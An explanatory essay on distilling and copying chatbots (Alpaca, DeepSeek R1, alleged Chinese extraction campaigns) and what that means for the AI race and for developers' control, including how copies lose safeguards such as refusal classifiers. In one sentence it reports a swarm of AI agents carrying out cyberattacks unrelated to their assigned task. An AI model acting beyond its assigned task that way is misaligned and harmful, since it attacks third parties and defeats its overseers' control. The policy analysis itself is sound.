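# Cheap Copies of Capable Chatbots and Their Effect on AI Progress and Control

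## What it means to copy a chatbot cheaply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model (a neural network that produces text) trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Building one of the most capable chatbots is expensive, but much of its behaviour can be copied very cheaply because each of its answers can be used to train another model. Researchers at Stanford University showed this in March 2023, when they used answers from an OpenAI model to make a model called Alpaca for under $600. By 2026, American developers were in dispute over the same basic technique with Chinese companies that publish strong models for anyone to download.

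Copying, in the broad sense, means reproducing a model's abilities without repeating its full development. How much this matters depends on what passes from the original model to the copy, which in turn depends on how developers build chatbots.

### Base model and post-training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network, called a base model, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. What the model learns is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Meta's LLaMA is a typical early example. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (*LLaMA*, 2023) trained its smallest version, with about seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. About four-fifths of the text came from crawls of the public web, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, books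 and published computer code.

A base model holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant, because it continues text rather than responding to it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments, while the version they had trained to follow instructions wrote the story.

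That further training is the second stage, called post-training, and Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, and the team trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make it more likely to produce the kind of answer that the reward model scored highly.

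This post-training took little computing. Training the base model had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a million billion operations a second, sustained for a day). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and the model that also went through reinforcement learning took 60, so post-training used less than 2 percent as much computing as the original training. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

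The scarce input in the second stage was human judgement about what a good answer looks like. Every reply from a finished chatbot reflects that judgement, so anyone who collects enough replies has a set of demonstrations without hiring the contractors. The first stage can't be copied this way, because a few thousand replies cannot contain everything a model learns from a trillion tokens of text. The copier still needs to obtain a base model.

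### Alpaca, step by step

In early 2023, Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. The Stanford team took the seven-billion-parameter version and then needed demonstrations to train it on.

Their recipe came from *Self-Instruct*, in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tried to do without most human-written training data. They wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example. A program drew eight instructions from this pool and gave them to GPT-3 as a numbered list to continue. GPT-3 generated new instructions and then, in response to further prompts, their inputs and answers. The program filtered out instructions too similar to ones already in the pool, along with tasks about images or graphs, which a text model usually cannot do. It added the rest to the pool and repeated the process until the pool held about 52,000 instructions.

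One author checked 200 of the examples and found only 54 percent valid in every part. Training GPT-3 on the data still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 that OpenAI's early instruction-following model achieved. Wang and colleagues also replaced the answers with ones from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model that had gone through post-training. GPT-3 did 10 percent better when trained on these answers than when trained on its own.

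Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues used that variation in *Alpaca*. They began with the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. They also asked for twenty instructions in each request, which cut the cost. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to produce the answers text-davinci-003 had given. This took three hours on eight A100 chips, the standard data-centre processors (GPUs) of the time, and would have cost under $100 from most cloud providers.

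The five students on the team tested Alpaca against text-davinci-003 on tasks that Wang and colleagues had written for evaluation, such as drafting emails and social media posts. They compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

The comparison is weak evidence that Alpaca matches its teacher. The judges had built Alpaca, each task was a single short exchange, and the team warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. Alpaca also seemed to invent facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the capital has been Dodoma for decades. The comparison does support a narrower claim, that on everyday requests a reader could hardly choose between the two models. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023),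 Tatsunori Hashimoto, a faculty member on the project, credited much of Alpaca's quality to LLaMA and called the base model "still a key bottleneck".

The team also released a public demo, with a content filter, a hidden statistical watermark in the text and terms that ruled out commercial use. They closed it on 21 March 2023, about a week after the launch, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. The code stayed public. The Stanford Daily reported that by early April more than 2,400 users had copied it, and one Stanford graduate had published a variant that could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card that sold for $55. Taori and colleagues had acknowledged at the release that anyone who obtained the weights, or trained a similar model, could get round the filter and the watermark.

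OpenAI's terms also forbade using its output to develop competing models, which the team cited as one reason to restrict Alpaca to academic research. But The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that such terms could stop imitators.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

People now call Alpaca's method distillation, with text-davinci-003 as the teacher and LLaMA as the student. The word originally had a stricter meaning. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to compress a large, slow network, or a group of networks, into one small enough to serve many users. An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information too. It might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability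 of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot. A student that learns to match all of these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, as well as the right answer.

The difficulty is that the numbers for wrong answers are often too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them. If the network gives label *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

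*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 99.9, 0.09 and 0.005 percent, and the student sees little except "BMW". At a temperature of 5 they become 72, 18 and 10 percent, and the resemblance is plain. The student trains at the high temperature and goes back to 1 for use.

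This worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made only 74. In another trial, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for the transfer. The smaller network still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely.

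Each time a language model generates a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer can train another of its own models on those probabilities, which is distillation in the strict sense. Outsiders generally cannot, because a closed model's API, the paid interface for sending it requests, returns the chosen text without the full set of probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes this point and suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for the current practice. Even so, "distillation" now ordinarily means training one model on the outputs of another.

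Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for their customers. Distillation is contested when a company does it on a large scale to a competitor's model, against the terms of use and often through disguised accounts. This can be called an extraction campaign. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running such campaigns, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which would make Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning.

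### Three routes to a copy

Distillation from a rival is only one way to copy, and arguments about Chinese models in particular tend to blur it with two others.

A follower can re-create a leader's methods without access to the leader's model, working from published papers, the product's public behaviour or informed guesses. The hardest case to classify has been DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI had already released such a model but kept its traces hidden. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting those traces by circumventing the API's restrictions. DeepSeek's researchers replied, in documents covered by Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that R1's success did not depend on training with rivals' outputs.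 The dispute matters for policy because hiding traces better and checking accounts more closely would help if R1's success came from OpenAI's traces, but even closing the API would have changed very little if DeepSeek worked out the method for itself.

The remaining route is to download a model and modify it, which is possible when the developer has released open weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines these as trained weights that anyone can download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. The downloader already has the results of the developer's first-stage work and doesn't need to imitate it. In *Glasseek* (2026), researchers turned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into an agent for deep search, which means answering research questions that take many steps of looking things up. They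 used about 240 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning, which would cost roughly $3,600 at $2 an hour.

The licence is the main restraint on someone who downloads a model. Some licences permit almost anything, including resale, while others set conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires companies that earn more than $20 million by running the model for customers to sign a separate agreement. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms.

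A single project can combine routes. Alpaca used weights from Meta and demonstrations from OpenAI, so either company could have stopped the project in that form by refusing.

### What the headline costs leave out

Alpaca's $600 therefore covers only the last step of a long process. It excludes whatever OpenAI spent to create the teacher model and the cost of developing LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues report that the final training run of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA took 82,432 GPU-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca's fine-tuning on the same type of chip. The LLaMA run would have cost up to $340,000 at the rate implied by Alpaca's bill, which was at most about $4 an hour. That figure excludes earlier development work. Meta's team used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the four LLaMA models, and the final runs account for only 777 of the estimated 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity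 used in the whole project.

DeepSeek's figures need the same care. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of $5.576 million for V3, the company's general-purpose model of December 2024, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also omits staff costs, and it uses the rental price instead of the cost of buying the chips and building a cluster of 2,048 of them.

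The headline cost later given for R1 was even lower, at about $300,000. The training section of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 512 H800 chips running for about 198 hours and then for about 80 more, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare the fine-tuning data. That comes to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The total excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and, more importantly, the base model R1 was built on, which The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model* says cost roughly $6 million.

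| Training run | Starting point | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 82,432 (A100) |
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 24 (A100) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 2,788,000 (H800) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3's base model | about 147,000 (H800) |
| Glasseek's search agent | Qwen3.5-9B | about 1,776 |

The chips differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but Alpaca and R1 each needed only a small fraction of the computing used to train the model they started from. The table also suggests that post-training, the second stage, has grown. V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2 percent of its total, while R1's took about 5 percent as much computing as all of V3. Most of the increase is reinforcement learning, and Interconnects points out that a rival's answers cannot replace this work because the student model has to generate its own attempts.

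The cost of the omitted research varies by company, and few disclose it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and found that final training runs used less than half of research computing at all three. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Companies that follow the leaders and borrow their ideas still have this expense. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing for experiments than for final runs.

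The low figures are still accurate. Alpaca did cost $600 for someone who already had LLaMA's weights and an OpenAI account. But that figure doesn't apply to a company that needs its own base model, and it is much too low for one that hopes to overtake the leader.

### Pace and control

Cheap copying raises two questions about AI. The first, about pace, is whether the most capable models improve faster or slower because others can copy them. Leaders are the developers at the frontier, and followers are developers who catch up partly by copying. The lag is the time between a leader's model reaching some level of ability and a follower's model matching it. A shorter lag does not by itself mean the frontier is moving faster, since followers can catch up while the leader improves at the same speed as before.

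The other question concerns control, meaning a developer's ability to decide who can use a capability and for what, to monitor its use, and to withdraw it. (In AI safety, "control" can also mean keeping an AI system from acting against its operators' wishes, which is a different problem.) A developer that offers a model only through an API can turn customers away, monitor requests, and switch the model off. It can also add safeguards, such as filters and training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has little control over the model beyond the terms of the licence.

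Copying a chatbot can affect control over AI without affecting progress. Alpaca did not advance the frontier, since it imitated a model that OpenAI was already selling, and Hashimoto did not expect it to change the competition between companies. But when Stanford switched off the demo, thousands of people already had the recipe, and neither Stanford nor OpenAI could take it back.

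## The case that cheap copying speeds the race and weakens control

Some people think cheap copying makes AI more dangerous on both counts, pace and control. Eliezer Yudkowsky made part of the case within days of Alpaca's release, and Anthropic and the US government made other parts in 2026. In its strongest form, the combined case runs as follows:

1. A developer that sells access to a model also supplies training data, because every answer is an example of what the model can do.
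2. A follower with a good enough base model can train on those answers and gain much of the leader's ability with less money and fewer chips.
3. Followers therefore catch up sooner, and the lag shrinks.
4. A leader with rivals close behind has less time to make its models safe, because any delay could cost it the lead.
5. The copy has the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor it or switch it off.
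6. The abilities in question are dangerous enough, or soon will be, for all this to matter.

The argument that cheap copying speeds the race depends on the lag shrinking and the leader losing time, while the argument that it weakens control requires only a copy without safeguards, however late it arrives. If followers always stayed two years behind, leaders would have time for safety work, but a two-year-old model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous without its safeguards. The race would be just as close even if every copy kept the original's safeguards. Both arguments fail if copying transfers little ability.

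Most of the premises are empirical. Researchers can measure how much a student model gains from its teacher, how long followers take to match leaders, and how often copies refuse dangerous requests. Whether a close race makes companies careless is also an empirical question, but it is harder to answer because nobody can rerun the race with a wider gap. The claim that future models will be dangerous is a forecast. Anthropic and the US government add the political judgement that an American lead is better than a Chinese one, which no test of a model could settle.

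### Yudkowsky's argument from Alpaca

In a Twitter thread on 14 March 2023, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that Alpaca had changed the economics of building chatbots. Base models were expensive, but their training data were mostly public, and Meta had just released a base model. Companies had relied partly on private fine-tuning data to hold off competitors, and Alpaca showed that selling access to a model gave competitors the benefit of those data.

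He compared this to a manufacturer who glimpses a rival's factory floor and soon makes a similar product. An AI competitor needs to see only the model's inputs and outputs.

Some readers replied that distillation was nothing new. Yudkowsky answered that the new discovery was how much easier and cheaper it is to extract fine-tuning than a whole model, if the copier has a base model comparable to the original's. That condition limits the argument, since a company whose base model is well ahead of everyone else's is much less exposed to this kind of copying.

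He didn't expect the law to help much either. No court had yet ruled on whether a company could stop others from selling models trained on its chatbot's answers. Even if a court ruled that it could, he thought the copies would appear on BitTorrent, a network for sharing files directly between users. The company would then keep its revenue but lose control of the capability.

Yudkowsky concluded that AI companies would be profitable only if they had an advantage over competitors independent of their model's capabilities, hid the model's underlying inputs and outputs from customers, or successfully sued anyone who cloned it.

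Anthropic does not fit this prediction well. It sells Claude's answers through an API, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that 80 to 90 percent of a rival's importance as a competitor came from the strength of its model. Yet *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that by September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public after two consecutive profitable quarters. Two quarters is a short record, and developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning traces, which is partly the concealment Yudkowsky described. Even so, the prediction looks too strong. One likely reason is that it ignored how long copying takes. A leader can sell its newest model while followers are still copying the previous one.

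When a reader asked whether building the largest models might now be uneconomical, Yudkowsky called that "the obvious implication". He added that he would not have shared a thought about AI business models that had the opposite implication. He wants companies to stop developing more powerful AI, so he had a reason to publicise an argument that might discourage investors. The argument could still be right, but he was sharing his thinking selectively.

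Yudkowsky's thread supports the argument that copying weakens control but, if anything, counts against the argument that it speeds the race. If copying makes frontier models unprofitable, companies have less reason to build them, and the frontier should advance more slowly. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* complains of the same loss of profit: American developers spend billions on training and try to earn it back from subscriptions and API fees, which copying undercuts.

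### Copying as a way round chip controls

The claim that copying helps followers catch up comes mainly from Anthropic and the US government, and it is largely about chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit the models that Chinese companies can train. Distillation weakens this policy because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. In a July 2026 statement written in Amodei's voice, Anthropic argued that distillation lets China build "much better models than its number of chips would ordinarily enable". Amodei added that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but could not make them equal or superior.

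Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the February post that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, attributes Chinese companies' rapid progress "in significant part" to abilities extracted from American models. Some observers had concluded from that progress that clever engineering could defeat the chip controls. The post adds that extraction on this scale itself requires advanced chips, in which case chip controls also limit copying.

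Amodei had given copying less weight a year earlier. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had made some important innovations and that its costs fit an industry trend of roughly fourfold reductions a year. He had not looked closely at reports that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. His account and Anthropic's later one could both be right, since the campaigns Anthropic described may have mattered more for subsequent Chinese models.

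American security agencies now give copying a larger role than Anthropic does. In their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. The agencies say it significantly shortens the companies' development times and lowers their training costs.

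Copying may also compound a follower's progress. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, point out that developers increasingly use AI to build AI. A follower that copies a good coding agent can use it to speed up its own work on its next model by generating training data, writing software and running evaluations.

Even people who want the United States to sanction the companies involved are unsure how much the copying helps. Wildeford and Bearman call the amount of ability transferred "unclear and disputed", because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training and don't always improve the result. Just Security, which also recommends sanctions, says outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign.

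### Amodei's two fears

Of the two dangers Amodei ranks in his July statement, the greater is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more thoroughly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he explained that autocrats currently depend on people to carry out their orders, and people are sometimes unwilling. AI could remove that limit by directing swarms of armed drones or by reading everyone's communications to find dissenters. He also worried that a lead in AI might sustain itself, since each generation helps build the next.

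This fear has little to do with open weights, because a government can use a model in its own army and police whether or not anyone else can download it. Amodei suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's military and security services. He had taken a similar view in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said that what matters most for security is how powerful a model is. This is why he opposes a ban on open-weight models but still objects to distillation by Chinese companies that publish their weights.

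His lesser fear is that individuals or small groups will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. Open weights do matter here, because developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights.

Amodei worries most about biology. Most people who want to kill on a large scale currently lack the skill to make a biological weapon, but a capable model could supply it. He also thinks AI might soon help an attacker quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

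One of Anthropic's main safeguards against the use of Claude for biological weapons is a classifier, a separate program that checks Claude's output and blocks anything related to them. In some models it accounts for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. A student model trained on Claude's answers cannot inherit the classifier, because it is not part of Claude. The student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included refusals, but a company collecting answers about coding has little reason to include them. Anthropic says copies are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards.

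Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites tests in which Chinese models complied with malicious requests far more often than American ones. These results are evidence of weaker safeguards, but they don't show that copying caused the difference. A company that puts little effort into refusals would get the same result with a model it built without copying.

American officials don't always mean the same thing by "safeguards". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in April that copying could strip out guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". His concern was political bias, which has little to do with biological weapons.

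Unguarded copies could also weaken the safeguards on American models. Several developers judge a release by its "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Wildeford and Bearman argue that once a less safe Chinese model is available, an American company can release a riskier model and still claim it adds little danger. They also expect companies to invest less in safety measures if copying can remove them.

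### The lead as time for safety work

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he thinks a lead over China makes AI safer. If the United States were two years ahead, its developers could perhaps spend six months making their models safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, whichever one took that time would fall behind. A single law can solve this problem among American companies by binding them all, but no authority can bind both governments.

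He thought the United States could keep a lead either by moving faster, which would leave less time for care, or by holding China back with chip controls. He preferred to rely on the controls as far as possible, but admitted that the plan might be futile. Distillation threatens that plan because it narrows the gap that the controls are supposed to widen.

Anthropic's May paper puts a number on the possible lead. It estimates that American models were then at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and argues that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation. The paper describes two versions of 2028:

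| | Washington acts | Washington does not act |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12 to 24 months, and growing | a few months |
| Access to chips | China has trouble smuggling chips or using them abroad | Chinese companies use smuggled, licensed and overseas chips |
| Distillation | American policy disrupts it | it continues |
| Expected result | democracies have time to set rules for AI | China spreads cheaper, nearly equal models through its economy, its army and foreign markets |

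In the favourable case, China would not match a major American advance from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper safety testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is for a scenario in which chip controls and action on distillation both work, so it is not an estimate of the effect of stopping copying alone.

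A lead over China also creates time for safety only if American developers use it that way, and they are racing one another too. If OpenAI and Google are close behind Anthropic, being two years ahead of DeepSeek doesn't let Anthropic pause for six months. To address this, Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The safety benefit of slowing China therefore depends on domestic regulation that, as he acknowledged in the essay, American policymakers had largely rejected.

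### Slowing the frontier or staying ahead

People who agree that copying is dangerous disagree about what should happen with frontier AI development. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superhuman AI everywhere, including in the United States. Wildeford and Bearman want the United States to keep its lead, which they think could become decisive once AI can substantially improve itself.

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had changed his position, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their assigned task. He thought an extra year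 or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

He still wants the United States to stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a complete pause and proposed trying to coordinate with China while keeping the chip controls. He also conceded that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field, even if it wants the lead so that it can set an example on safety.

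China may not accept such an arrangement. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the September essay also urged Washington to bar sales of powerful chips to China and crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and that Beijing reacted with hostility. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place.

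If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, an American slowdown would be less risky. A company that gets most of its new abilities from American models has less to copy when those models improve more slowly, and it can't overtake them by copying alone. The security agencies believe distillation is the core of Chinese development. If they are right, slowing the American frontier should slow the Chinese one too. The danger of being overtaken comes from whatever Chinese companies can do without copying.

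### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Cheap copies compete with Claude, and chip controls hold back the companies that make those copies. A coordinated slowdown could also benefit a company that is already ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

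In July, Amodei responded to accusations that Anthropic was seeking a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. He agreed that a ban would shield American companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. His reply was about open weights, and Anthropic still has a commercial interest in a crackdown on distillation, which he does support and which would also protect Claude's sales.

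Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by self-interest. It declines to sell Claude in China, citing national security, and so gives up customers there. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

The conflict of interest matters most where outsiders have to take the company's word. Anthropic identified the February campaigns largely from its own account and traffic records, with some corroboration from other companies. It also made the broader claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on copying, but did not estimate how large that part is.

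## The case that computing power matters more than copying

Nathan Lambert and Beren Millidge, two researchers who train language models, think many people overstate how much copying contributes to Chinese AI. They agree that a rival's answers are useful, but argue that these help mainly at the start of post-training and that most of a strong model's ability comes afterwards, from reinforcement learning that each developer has to run on its own chips. Epoch AI was more cautious in its April 2026 essay "Keeping up with the GPTs". It considered computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but thought copying probably narrows the gap.

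Lambert and Millidge also have a stake in the matter, because restrictions on distillation could hurt work like theirs. Both know the methods first-hand from using them to help build open models. Lambert worked until mid-2026 on Olmo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, and he writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. In Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he disclosed that he now advises Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data from human experts. Millidge's company, Zyphra, also trains on other models' outputs.

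### What copied answers do

Lambert sets out his view most fully in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, from the summer of 2026. A follower that wants to improve its model in some field collects prompts, has a leader's model answer them, preferably with reasoning traces, and uses the answers for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert says such datasets have held around a million prompts. The follower's model picks up the leader's phrasing as well as its methods, which is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

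The student model can now make a sensible attempt at problems in the new field, but it is still far behind the best open-weight models. The developer then generates more examples, filters them, and trains the model with a long run of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning uses text from a different source. Researchers call a model's current way of choosing tokens its policy. Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere, such as a human expert, a rival's model or an older version of itself. Alpaca's fine-tuning was entirely off-policy.

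DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, shows why the source matters. The model answers the same question several times and a program checks each answer. As Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then compares the reward *r*ᵢ of each answer with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

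If *A*ᵢ is positive, the algorithm makes that answer more likely in future, and if it is negative, less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Suppose the model gets 4 of the 16 right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four right answers and less likely to repeat the twelve wrong ones. Sixteen perfect answers from Claude could not train the model in the same way, because they contain none of the mistakes that this particular model makes.

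A follower therefore has to run its own model a very large number of times. The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* imply about 5.3 million attempts in one training run (10,400 updates with 512 answers each), and the longest could reach 65,536 tokens. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Lambert recalled a figure of 20 to 40 million attempts for a more recent run at the American developer Thinking Machines.

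In practice, on-policy training is a matter of degree. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 updates from them, so most updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. Those answers were still much closer to the model's own behaviour than any a rival could supply.

### R1-Zero

R1-Zero, the experimental model that DeepSeek built on the way to R1, is the best evidence that a follower can do without a rival's reasoning traces. DeepSeek started with V3's base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It asked the model only to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to that format. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had shown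 it no examples of either.

R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in alternating stages and tested the model after each one.

| Stage | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Following instructions (IFEval) | General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
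| R1, after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after a second, larger fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after a final round of reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The finished R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on this mathematics test, but it followed instructions far better. The second fine-tuning used roughly 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field. Of these, the reasoning examples were the best of those generated by DeepSeek's own model. R1-Zero also helped seed R1's reasoning, according to Lambert in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, so DeepSeek could use its own model as a teacher.

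However, R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from other models. DeepSeek trained its base model on web pages, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of these contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add such data on purpose. The experiment shows that a follower does not need to train on a rival's traces during post-training, but it does not show what would happen with a base model that had never seen AI-written text. Millidge raises the same doubt about a recent Microsoft model that also developed its reasoning from scratch, since reasoning traces are now widespread online.

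R1-Zero also learned from problems that a program can check quickly, mainly in mathematics and coding competitions. DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, where testing each attempt takes much longer, and R1 was little better than V3 at that work. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax later tried to copy Claude's abilities in coding and tool use. R1-Zero is therefore weaker evidence about the abilities that followers have most recently tried to copy.

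### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

A follower that gets hold of a leader's reasoning traces may still gain less than it hoped. Lambert and Brand discuss OpenThoughts, a series of public projects that build reasoning datasets for fine-tuning. Lambert says the best open dataset uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small reasoning model from Alibaba. He says many researchers, himself included, have tried and failed to improve on it by using answers from a much stronger model.

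Nobody knows why, but Lambert suspects that the student's earlier training may be too closely matched to Alibaba's models. If so, a developer would have to redo that training before a new teacher could help. Lambert says he does not know whether he could make an Olmo model smarter, even with unlimited reasoning traces from Claude or Gemini.

If this also holds for the largest models, keeping the newest American models away from Chinese companies would hurt them less than it seems, because an older or open-weight model might be just as good a source of training data. But the evidence comes from public research, much of it on small models. Lambert thinks Chinese developers do use strong Claude models for some of their fine-tuning data, and jokes that he would love them to tell him how to make it work. They may have found a method that they haven't published.

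### What a follower still has to build or buy

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, each made up of a task, a place for the model to work on it (such as a computer with a faulty program), and a way to score the result. A good environment is hard for current models and has no loophole that lets them score well without doing the task. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, attributed many recent gains in AI to environments that resemble the tests developers want to do well on. He added that keeping up across several fields takes sophisticated training software that some open-model developers may lack.

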